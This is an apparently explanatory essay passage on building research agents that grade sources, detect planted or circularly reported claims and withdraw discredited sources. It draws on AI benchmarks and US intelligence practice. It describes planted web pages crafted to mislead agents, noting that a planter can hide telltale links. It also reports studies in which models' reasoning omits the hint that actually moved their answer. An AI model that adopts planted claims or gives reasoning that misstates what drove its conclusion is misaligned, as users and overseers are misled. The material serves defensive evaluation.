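*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested these steps on 100 weakly sourced claims about invented things. Each scenario has five web pages that give the same answer, all dependent on one weak origin. In one scenario, the question is the melting point of an alloy called Karneth bronze. Four pages give 924 °C as an established figure, and all four cite a blogger who melts scrap in a garage furnace and admits that the number is a hunch.

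For 96 of the scenarios, the researchers also made a matched control, in which independent primary records support the same value. For Karneth bronze, the records include a laboratory's heat measurements and a certified registry entry. The controls show whether a model is avoiding errors by doubting everything.

Twelve models answered each question and said how well established the answer was. Another model then judged whether each answer presented the value as established fact. The majority of five human volunteers agreed with its judgement on all 72 answers sampled.

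| Model | Weak claims presented as established | Well-sourced claims presented as established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |
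| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |

The six models that most often presented weak claims as established pointed to agreement among several sources in 79 percent of those cases. They could follow a warning, though. In a version of the scenarios where one page carried an editor's note saying that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, no model presented more than 4 percent of the claims as established.

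Claude Sonnet 4.6's 79 percent partly reflects the test. The pages had placeholder web addresses, which Sonnet gave as a reason for doubt in 13 of the controls. With a plainer prompt, it accepted 94 of the 96 controls and still accepted none of the weak claims.

The exact rates depend on which model wrote the scenarios. The five commercial models with high rates averaged 67 percent on the original set, which Claude Opus drafted. They averaged 31 percent on a smaller set by o3 and 39 percent on one by Gemini 3.1 Pro. All ten commercial models stayed in the same group, high or low, in every set, but the two Qwen models did not.

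### Changing only the links

The weak scenarios contain two kinds of clue, admissions in the origin itself and the links that lead back to it. To separate them, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page had the same neutral style. The two versions of a pair differed only in two citations, so that the pages traced back to a single origin in one version and to two independent origins in the other.

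| Model | Presented as established, one origin | Presented as established, two origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers decisively. The five models not shown in the table barely changed theirs or shifted slightly in the wrong direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested separately, also responded strongly, moving from 18 to 99.

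Haiku and Sonnet had seemed almost unaffected by weak sourcing in the earlier scenarios, but here they accepted most of the claims with a single origin. Earlier, they had evidently been reacting to how the origin was worded. When the researchers rewrote the origin pages as personal guesses, no model presented more than 4 of the 100 claims as established, even when a claim had two origins.

Someone planting a source will not describe it as a guess. The false review of Orison Fabrication reads like any other trade article, so a model that relies on a source's stated weaknesses would miss it. Following links protects better, but a planter can leave those out too. LaunderBench shows which page cites which in every scenario and does not test what happens when links are missing.

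### Right diagnosis, wrong answer

When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the sourcing of weak claims in 100 scenarios, it correctly marked 97 as resting on a single unverified origin or on circular reporting. Yet it had presented 72 of the same claims as established when it was asked only to answer the question. A smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, labelled all 100 correctly but presented 32 as established. These models' errors came mostly from failing to reflect the grade in the answer.

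The gap persists when one step of a system hands its work to the next. The researchers had a model read the pages and write a short briefing, then had the same model answer from the briefing alone. In a second version, the answering step also received the label the model had given the sourcing. In a third, the briefing and label came from Claude Opus. The table shows the results for the 100 weak claims.

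| Model | Labelled correctly | Established, own briefing only | Established, own label added | Established, Opus briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o called 76 of the weak claims established when it had only its own summary, but only 3 when its label was attached, and those were the 3 it had mislabelled. The summary had left out a judgement that the model was able to make. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same loss when one agent passes a polished answer to a second agent that is supposed to check it. The CIA made a similar mistake when it sent out reports from Soviet double agents without including its suspicions about them.

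On a subset of 30 scenarios, GPT-4o mini still presented 22 claims as established after receiving a complete list of which page cited which. When the researchers told it the type of source instead, it presented none as established.

### A fixed provenance record

The label was part of a short provenance record with four entries: the value, the type of sourcing, whether anyone had verified the value, and the basis for that judgement. The type had to be "independent primary sources", "single unverified origin", "circular reporting" or "unknown". When Claude Opus filled in the record, the four answering models presented all 384 well-sourced claims as established and none of the 400 weak ones (100 per model).

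A program that turned the same computer-readable record into a standard English sentence produced identical results, so the format was not the reason for this success. A fixed record preserves the decision exactly, including a decision to trust. But when Opus wrote the warning in its own words, it sometimes added other reservations, which led the models to withhold "established" from 40 of the 384 well-sourced claims.

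Models also tend to follow the record when it is wrong. When GPT-4.1 mini filled in the records, it wrongly marked 41 of the 100 weak claims as independently sourced. The four answering models then gave 164 answers based on a wrong record and 236 based on a correct one. They presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 and in none of the 236. Someone who deceives the labelling model can therefore deceive the models that rely on its records.

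The labelling model needs testing on both weak and well-sourced claims. Mistral 7B labelled all 100 weak claims correctly, but only because it labelled nearly everything weak. It got just 1 of the 96 well-sourced controls right. GPT-5 mini labelled every claim in both groups correctly, so the job does not require the largest model available.

These results cover one claim at a time, while a research report may contain hundreds. The labels also had no option for a single reliable source that other pages repeat, a common pattern in news reporting. Jiao and colleagues added a count of independent sources to the version of the record they released.

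They also collected 20 real cases of circular reporting, such as the hoax that a Scot named Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster. When given pages that repeated the false claims, GPT-4o mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Claude Opus presented 1. Opus sometimes drew on memorized debunkings, so this comparison is weaker evidence of how well the models read provenance than the invented scenarios are.

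### Knowing a source's record without using it

The same gap appears when the grade should come from a source's track record. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models pairs of sources that disagreed. Later verification had confirmed 7 of 8 past reports from one source and 4 of 8 from the other. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which of the two answers it supported. Then they swapped the records and changed nothing else.

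| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

A change of 100 points means the model always switched to the source with the better record. Zhang and colleagues do not count either choice as correct, because the evidence never establishes which answer is true. But if nothing else separated the reports, the stronger record would favour its source's answer by (7/8) / (1/8) = 7 to 1. The weaker record, half right and half wrong, would favour neither answer. A model that ignores the swap therefore discards useful evidence that it has been shown to understand.

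GPT-5.4 did respond to some evidence, since its choices changed by 70 points when the researchers varied whether reports came from independent observations. A developer who tests only one criterion could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

The researchers also tried to make three Qwen models use the records. Restating the relevant facts in prose just before the decision raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points in one of the larger models and from 5 to 14 in the other. Arranging those facts in a structured ledger made no clear further difference. Adding a rule for weighing the evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both larger models. The smallest model hardly responded to the records in any version.

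In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used real news sites to distinguish grading sources badly from failing to use the grades. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named site gave a different number, and measured how far its answer moved. Across 13 models, the size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

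In one version of the test, the models rated the site's reliability before reconsidering their answers. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with published ratings, which measures how well they graded the site. Changes in their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, which measures how far they used those grades. Because both the grading and the use of grades were imperfect, the correlation between changes in their answers and published reliability rose to only 0.09. Newer models, up to GPT-5, were no better than older ones at favouring reliable sources.

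Giving the model a numerical grade does not guarantee that it will use the number sensibly. On a question with four options, suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. Its suggestion has a likelihood ratio of

r / ((1 − r) / 3) = 3r / (1 − r)

At r = 0.9 the ratio is 27. At r = 0.25 it is 1, so the suggestion should have no effect, and below 0.25 it should make the suggested option less likely. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested small Qwen and Gemma models with sources described as 25 percent or 0 percent accurate. Both models still moved substantially towards the suggested answer. They moved away from it when told outright that it was wrong, so they could use negative evidence when they didn't have to infer it from the source's accuracy.

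Larger models also differ in how much a source's stated reliability affects them. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong suggestions and described the source as right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. By the study's measure of how often models followed the suggestions, a Gemma model's rate rose from 1 to 9 to 59 percent as the stated reliability increased. Claude's rate was 2 to 3 percent at the two lower grades and 20 percent at the highest. GPT-5.4's rate stayed between 7 and 10 percent. Its resistance was useful in this test because every suggestion was wrong, but the stated grade had almost no influence on it.

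### Whether written reasoning reveals what moved the answer

A developer could read the agent's written reasoning to see whether it used its grades. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how far such reasoning can be trusted. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

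Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, it acknowledged the hint 70 percent of the time, with a range from 40 to 90 percent. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 75 percent of the time in this test. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, the model may have changed, and the two studies may have judged acknowledgement differently. Classifying Young's data a second way gave an overall rate of 83 percent instead of 70, so these rates are approximate.

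How often the models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a hint obtained through unauthorised access 79 percent of the time, but a Stanford professor's opinion only 54 percent of the time. Of these hints, the professor's opinion is the most similar to an outlet's reputation.

Readers of the final answer learn even less. Young searched for words that referred to the hint and found them in about 88 percent of the models' reasoning but only 29 percent of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, a user who sees only the report cannot tell that a source's name determined the conclusion.

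*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt a model to look for an argument, and the argument might then determine the answer. The reasoning would be incomplete but not false. The omission still matters for source grading because the model might never have found the argument without the professor's name.

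Researchers can also test directly whether a written step drives the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small Qwen models puzzles that required looking up a chain of invented facts. They took the model's internal activity from a run where one step had a different result and inserted it where the model had written that step. If the answer depended on the step, it should change to the one the new result implied.

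It did so 77 percent of the time in the larger model, so the model's answers depended on most of the written steps. In the smaller model, the rate fell from 68 percent on two-step puzzles to 30 percent on six-step ones. Editing the text of a step is much easier, but it changed the larger model's answer 88 percent of the time, overstating the step's role by 11 points. After an edit, the model may simply be rereading the altered transcript.

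Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, likewise conclude that a resemblance between an explanation and a model's internal concepts is not enough, and they recommend removing the concepts to see whether the answer changes. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it agrees with the answer and changing the reasoning has an effect.

### Why a tidy grading table is weak evidence

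Suppose the heat pump report ends with a table that grades every source and claim, and the sources behind its conclusion have the best grades. An agent would produce such a table whether it used the grades to reach its conclusion or reached the conclusion first and then filled in suitable grades. The table is about equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Citations have the same weakness. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can answer from memory and then attach a plausible source that played no part in the answer. An agent could also grade almost everything B2, as the soldiers in the US Army exercise did, and then its grades couldn't favour one conclusion over another.

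Even varied and honest grades can fail to determine the conclusion. The Admiralty code does not specify whether a B4 report should outweigh a D2 report that contradicts it, so an agent could follow either one and cite the table as justification. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines this problem in models that grade other models' work. A rubric may list safety and brevity without specifying which matters more. If a model then gives a firm verdict that depends on an unstated choice between them, the paper calls this "silent value completion."

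*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements of how well LLM judges' scores on separate criteria explain their overall verdicts. The scores explained 74 percent of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o mini but only 10 percent for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Even a high figure would not show that the scores determined the verdicts, since a model could choose its verdict first and adjust the scores to match.

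Some research systems already hide source grades from the reader. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes MS-Agent, whose searching agents write notes that give each source address a quality tier. The agents that write the report work from these notes. A developer can change a source's tier to test whether a low tier makes the report more cautious.

### Tests a developer can run

*Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes a general method for agents: replace one step of the reasoning with a contradictory one, rerun the agent from that point, and compare the answers. A developer can do the same with source grades by saving the agent's notes just before the step under test. For the heat pump report, the tests might look like this:

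| Change | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Only the grade of the 2 percent figure, from B2 to E5 | The report qualifies the figure or stops relying on it |
| Only the provenance, from a university's trial to the dealer's own count | The grade falls, and the report becomes more cautious |
| Only the outlet's name, between two unfamiliar sites with identical files | Neither the grade nor the report changes |
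| Only the number of copies of the dealer's claim | Neither the grade nor the report changes |
| A well-sourced figure in place of the dealer's | The report states it plainly |

As in the Admiralty grading test proposed earlier, the outlets should be unfamiliar, and some should have names that resemble famous ones. The last change in the table catches an agent that passes all the other tests by hedging everything.

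Each test needs many runs because a model's wording varies between runs. Suppose the agent states the 2 percent figure without qualification in 45 of 50 runs with a B2 grade and in 43 of 50 with an E5. Chance could easily produce that difference of 4 percentage points. If the count with an E5 were 5 of 50 instead, the difference would be 80 points, and the grade would clearly be affecting the report.

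An agent that still has the dealer's page may detect that the altered grade doesn't match it, and may be right to ignore the grade. The developer should therefore run the grade test once with the pages available and once with only the notes. Editing the grade gives a separate model that writes the report from the notes the same kind of input it would get in ordinary use. But if one model does everything in a single conversation, the result may overstate the grade's role, as text editing did in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's puzzles.

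The developer should record both the grade and the conclusion, since one can change without the other. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), attributing an answer to the model itself instead of another assistant raised the answer's reliability rating by about 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but the error correction rate was 100 percent in both cases.

The agent's explanations need a separate test. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed one concept at a time in a question, measured the effect on the model's answer, and compared it with the reasons the model gave. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the model. A research agent could list the facts that determined a grade, such as who ran and funded the trial. The developer could then change each fact about the source in turn and check whether the listed ones affected the grade most.

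The pattern of failures indicates where to look for the fault. If the grade stays the same when the provenance changes, the developer can ask the agent to identify who ran the trial. A wrong answer means the agent misread the provenance; otherwise, it did not apply the grading criteria. If the grade changes but the report does not, better grading instructions are unlikely to help, because the agent is not using its grades.

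## Recording sources, withdrawing bad ones and assembling the procedure

An agent can apply its grades faithfully and still reach a false conclusion, because a source it had good reason to trust may turn out to be a fabricator. Somebody then has to find every conclusion that relied on that source. US intelligence agencies failed to do this in 2002, even though one of them had already identified a fabricator and warned the others.

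### A warning that nobody attached to the report

The fabricator was the Iraqi major whom the Iraqi National Congress had introduced to the Defense Department. He told the Defense HUMINT Service that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He passed a polygraph, according to The Vindicator's *Source wasn't trusted*. Defense HUMINT nevertheless sent the other agencies a fabrication notice, a warning that a source has made things up, in May 2002.

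The WMD Commission found that Defense HUMINT did not recall the major's report or attach the notice to it electronically, so an analyst who opened the report saw no warning. The analyst had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same man, which its text did not necessarily show.

Within months the report was back in use, contributing to the October 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons and to Colin Powell's February 2003 speech at the United Nations. A Defense HUMINT manager who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that the passage on mobile laboratories drew on the major's account. In 2004 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, acknowledged that analysts had missed the notice.

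Defense HUMINT then began to reissue a fabricator's reports with the warning attached. But in 2005 the agencies still had no system that recorded which finished assessments relied on which reports, so they could mark a report as bad without knowing which assessments to correct.

A conclusion can also depend indirectly on a bad source. Curveball's stories about biological weapons made some analysts surer that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons too. One CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from the confidence about biological ones. When the CIA recalled Curveball's reports in 2004, the judgement on chemical weapons also needed review, but searching its citations for his reports might not have revealed the connection.

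Every conclusion should be traceable to its sources, including sources that support it only through another conclusion. Withdrawing a source should start a review of every conclusion that depends on it.

### What Directives 203 and 206 require

Congress responded to the failures over Iraq and the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a law requiring standards for intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It revised them in 2015 and approved them again in 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

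ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) tells analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. The description can cover a source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the possibility of deception. The Admiralty code leaves out much of this.

Analysts must also express probability with a fixed set of terms:

| Probability | Term | Permitted alternative |
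|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are, whereas likelihood describes how probable the event is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 90 percent estimate that came from one informant. To keep readers from confusing the two, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. But it did not define the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University has pointed out that agencies use them inconsistently.

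The directive also requires analysts to separate evidence, assumptions and judgements. In the heat pump example, the missing register entry is evidence, the belief that the institute lists nearly all its certificates is an assumption, and the conclusion that the pump probably has no certificate is a judgement. When a judgement depends on an assumption, analysts have to state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They also have to explain how a judgement differs from what they published before.

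ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite a source whenever a specific part of the analysis depends on it. They should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. Background reading goes in a separate list, which analysts may not pad to show how widely they searched. If a source can change or disappear, as a web page can, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. Federal News Network reports that ODNI added a standard in December 2024 for citing public and commercial data, including services that use AI.

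Directive 206 strongly encourages, but does not require, a short statement about the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most, and which ones really corroborate or contradict each other. The October 2002 assessment needed such a statement because it attributed its claim about Iraq's mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources", when Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them and each of the others had supplied one.

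Neither directive sets out what an agency must do with its old assessments when it withdraws a source. Citations list the sources behind each assessment, but an agency withdrawing a source needs to find every assessment that cites it.

### Whether raters agree that a report complies

ODNI's reviewers score a report on each standard, usually from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). Two reviewers agree on the scores and a third checks them (van Gelder, 2019, *The ODNI Rating Scale*). The scores are of little use if another team would score the same report differently.

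Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, ran what they describe as the first test of this. They asked 41 postgraduate students to rate 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students rating each report. The intraclass correlation, which is close to 0 when raters agree no better than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.29. People usually agree more than this about common sense, which counts against the critics who had dismissed the standards as common sense.

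A second group of 36 students first spent 45 minutes scoring a practice report together. Their agreement was 0.61, and their scores also correlated more strongly with those of experienced evaluators (0.61 instead of 0.29). They still disagreed about how well a report described its sources, whether its logic was sound and whether its judgements were accurate.

The improvement is uncertain because both agreement figures have margins of error that include zero. The researchers also chose the second group's reports because the first group had disagreed most about them, and unusually low agreement tends to rise when measured again, even without training.

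van Gelder describes a later experiment by the same research project, in which 15 people rated 64 reports after training. Agreement was 0.37 for a rater working alone and 0.61 for the average of three. Three raters, the number ODNI uses, therefore seem to be about the minimum. Some of the participants said that the scale encouraged box-ticking. A tired rater could reward a report for labelling some statements as assumptions, without asking whether it had found the assumptions that mattered.

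Neither experiment tested whether reports that follow the standards reach more accurate conclusions. The National Intelligence University (2024) reports that supporters and many critics consider the standards necessary but not sufficient for good analysis, and believe they have improved the weakest analysis more than the best.

### Language models and the standards

John Borek and Seth Marcotte used ODNI's scale to compare Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models had trouble describing source quality, expressing uncertainty and separating facts from assumptions and judgements. They scored best on considering alternatives, being relevant to the reader and arguing clearly.

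This pattern is awkward for a research agent because fluent writing can make an argument seem clear even when the evidence is poor, and the models are weak on the standards that would expose a planted source. Raters who treated the standards as a checklist may have exaggerated the difference. The US Air Force still lists how to verify a model's compliance with Directive 203 as a research question, in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*.

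*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) describes what a tool would have to do to meet two of the nine standards. McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, imagines a surveillance team following a suspected spy. The team reports that the suspect drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that summarises this as "drove evasively" has replaced three facts with an interpretation. It should report the facts first, then add that they may indicate an attempt to shake off surveillance, and cite a source on what such attempts look like. If a later report establishes that somebody else was driving, the tool has to change its conclusion.

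### Withdrawing a source from an agent's memory

A research agent that saves only notes such as "Maker B: 2% failure rate in field trial" is in the same position as the analysts who opened the major's report. To make withdrawal possible, the agent should store these items with every claim:

- the exact passage, the page's address, the time of retrieval and a saved copy
- the origin of the claim and the pages through which it passed
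- the grades, with the reasons for them
- an identifier for every note, conclusion and report that uses the claim

The last item lets an ordinary program trace a source to the conclusions that rely on it. When someone withdraws the dealer's blog, the program marks for review the note about the 2 percent figure, the comparison of makers that used the note, and the recommendation that used the comparison.

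The program should keep the withdrawn page and mark it as withdrawn. If the program deleted the page, the agent could find it again next week and save it as a new source. Summaries need more work, because one saved paragraph may combine the dealer's figure with claims from four other sources. If asked to edit out the dealer's contribution, the model may remove only the number and keep the conclusion based on it. It is safer to discard the paragraph and have the model rewrite it from the remaining claims, in a new conversation that does not contain the withdrawn text.

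A bad source can also skew what the agent searches for, which is harder to reverse. Suppose the agent read on a planted page that one brand of compressor causes most breakdowns, and then ran ten searches on compressors. The pages it found may all be genuine, but it never looked at fans or valves. The record should also show which source prompted each search, so that the agent can go back and look for other causes.

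An agent with long-term memory can carry a bad claim from one user's task to another's months later. The program also has to search those memories, and readers who have already received a report containing the claim need a correction.

An adversary can also exploit withdrawal by using a false accusation to discredit a genuine source, as happened to the two agents who escaped during the Englandspiel. The program should record who withdrew a source and why, and should be able to restore the source.

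### The procedure in order

The methods fit together in eight steps. "Code" in the table means an ordinary program whose rules a developer can read.

| Step | Who decides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the origin | Code saves the page, and a model identifies the origin | One model call per page, and storage |
| 2. Grade source and claim | Code assigns the letter, and a second model assigns the number | One call per claim; honest new sites start at F |
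| 3. Merge copies | Code compares texts, and a model follows links and credits | Some true claims lose support |
| 4. Test for deception | A model answers the questions, and code applies the threshold | Extra searches and false alarms |
| 5. Compare hypotheses | A model estimates the probabilities, and code combines them | Several calls per hypothesis |
| 6. Fix the permitted confidence | Code | More hedged sentences |
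| 7. Write | A model that sees the record but not the pages | Detail that the record omits |
| 8. Recheck before release | A different model and code, plus a person if the stakes are high | A second round of searching, and the person's time |

*Recording the origin* is well supported, because models given an accurate provenance record presented no weakly sourced claims as established. Getting an accurate record is harder. Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* tested 13 models on identifying and describing 646 attributions in 43 news articles, and only two reached 80 percent accuracy. The model should be allowed to write "unknown", and a developer should check a sample of its records by hand.

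For the *grades*, code looks up the source's letter grade in a list of sites with checked records. The second model, which isn't given the research plan or the draft, grades the claim and notes the source's access and motive. This step has the least evidence behind it, since nobody seems to have published a test of models that assign both grades.

*Merging copies* has to come before any counting. It worked well against reprinted lies in the experiment by Metales and colleagues. It can also change a grade from the previous step, because a claim that five pages seemed to confirm may turn out to have no independent support. Code should therefore treat the number in that grade as provisional until the merging is finished.

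The next two steps take many model calls, and the evidence for them is mixed. Nobody has measured how often the *deception checklists* are right, and *comparing hypotheses* in a matrix did not make British analysts more accurate. An agent can reduce the number of calls by applying both steps only to claims that would change its answer. If 8 out of 300 claims qualify, and each needs five model calls, the two steps add 40 calls instead of 1,500. A person should set the losses that determine the threshold, because neither a model nor code can determine how much a wrong answer would hurt the user.

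Code sets the *permitted confidence* by converting the probability into one of ODNI's terms. The writing model may use a weaker term but not a stronger one. Directive 203 doesn't define confidence levels, so a developer has to. One measurable definition is how far the probability would fall if the most important origin were withdrawn.

The model that writes the report attaches a claim's identifier to each factual sentence. Code can then recheck that every identifier exists, that its source has not been withdrawn, and that the wording stays within the limit. The reviewing model searches again for evidence on the main claims, excluding pages already in the record so that it does not count the same planted page as confirmation.

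A person should make the final decision when an error could cause someone to lose their health, savings or liberty. McMahon argues that the human analyst must remain responsible for the assessment in every case. An analyst with two minutes to approve a report with 300 citations can't meaningfully exercise that responsibility, so the program should show the analyst the few claims the answer depends on.

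### Six pages and two origins

Suppose the user asks whether Maker B's heat pumps fail less than 3 percent of the time in cold climates. The agent gives the claim a prior probability of 0.2 and finds six pages that support it. One is the dealer's blog with the 2 percent figure. The trade site, the buyers' guide, a comparison site and a forum post repeat it. The sixth page is a housing association's maintenance report, which counts repairs to the association's own pumps.

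The record shows that five of the pages go back to the dealer, so merging them leaves two origins. A count by someone with access and no stake in the answer has the likelihood ratio of 9 used earlier. The dealer has a stake in the answer because it sells these pumps, and a one in ten chance that the figure was planted lowers the dealer's ratio to 4.8.

| How the agent counts | Odds | Probability | Term |
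|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent pages | 0.25 × 9⁶ ≈ 132,860 | over 0.9999 | Beyond the scale |
| Two origins | 0.25 × 4.8 × 9 = 10.8 | 0.92 | Very likely |
| Dealer withdrawn | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | 0.69 | Likely |
| Dealer's page deleted, other five counted separately | 0.25 × 9⁵ ≈ 14,762 | over 0.9999 | Beyond the scale |

The agent may write that Maker B's failure rate is very likely below 3 percent. It should state in a separate sentence that the estimate is based on two counts, one of them by a dealer who sells the pumps.

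Before release, the reviewing model finds a statement from the dealer admitting that the field trial never took place. The program withdraws the dealer as an origin, which removes all five pages, and the permitted term falls to "likely". In the last row, an agent deletes only the page found to be false, so the four copies still count as separate sources and the probability barely changes.

The probability of 0.69 is calculated as if the dealer had never made the claim. If dealers invent good figures more often when the real ones are bad, the invention is evidence against Maker B, and the probability should be lower.

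The 0.92 also assumes that the housing association counted for itself. Let q be the probability that it took its figure from the dealer. The ratio for the two origins together is then

((1 − q) × 0.91 × 0.9 + q × 0.91) / ((1 − q) × 0.19 × 0.1 + q × 0.19)

At q = 0.1 the probability falls to 0.85, and at q = 0.3 it falls to 0.75, which changes the permitted term to "likely". Raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.3 that the dealer's claim is planted lowers the probability only from 0.92 to 0.85. The agent should therefore next search for how the housing association got its number.

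### An acceptance test

Most of the evidence concerns one step at a time. No published experiment appears to have tested all eight steps together, and steps can interfere with each other, as two defences did for one model when Zhu and colleagues combined them. A developer should compare an agent that uses the procedure with the same agent without it.

The test could use 100 questions about invented subjects, each in two versions, one with only honest pages and one with planted pages added. The planted pages should include exact copies, rewrites, pairs of unlinked articles that agree, and false accusations against genuine sources. The honest pages should include surprising claims that are true and well supported, since a suspicious agent is most likely to reject those. Some planted pages should come from people who have read the procedure and are trying to defeat it.

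The developer records three results:

- *Planted claims adopted:* the share of planted claims that the report endorses
- *True claims rejected:* the share of well-supported true claims that the report denies, omits or hedges more than the evidence warrants
- *Cost:* the money, waiting time and minutes of human review per report

Let s be the share of claims that are planted, A the share of those that the agent adopts, and R the share of true claims that it rejects. With L and M as the losses from the two kinds of error and C as the added cost, the expected loss per claim is

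s × A × L + (1 − s) × R × M + C

The next table uses invented results, with L = 20 and M = 4 as in the earlier heat pump example.

| Agent | A | R | C | Loss if 1 claim in 100 is planted | Loss if 1 in 10 is planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the procedure | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.19 | 1.17 |
| With the procedure | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The procedure prevents most of the adoptions in both columns, but it is worthwhile only if more than about 3.5 percent of claims are planted. Below that, the harm from rejecting true claims and the cost of running the procedure outweigh the benefit. A developer with these results might use the full procedure for telephone numbers and product recommendations, and a shorter one for medieval history.

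A single total can hide a serious weakness. Van Gelder objects to adding up scores on ODNI's scale for this reason, since a report with terrible logic could still do well overall. The developer should therefore also set a separate limit for each result before running the test, such as at most 5 percent of planted claims adopted and at most 5 percent of true claims rejected. A hundred planted claims are barely enough to check such a limit, because even if the agent adopts none, its true adoption rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

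An evaluation should score the investigation separately from the report, because an agent that never retrieved the planted page has not shown that it can resist one. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate cyberattacks, measures what the agent found separately from what it reported. *LEGION* also uses a model to judge part of the report. The researchers checked 100 of the model's judgements by hand and agreed with 98.

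To test withdrawal, the developer withdraws one source after the agent has delivered its report. The developer then scores the agent on the share of dependent sentences it revises and the share of unrelated sentences it leaves alone. An agent that rewrites the whole report would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

These scores measure reports, not the decisions people make with them. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, found no paper that measured whether AI support led to better decisions. A developer could start by splitting a group of volunteers in half, giving each half reports from a different version of the agent, and counting how many in each half choose the more reliable heat pump.
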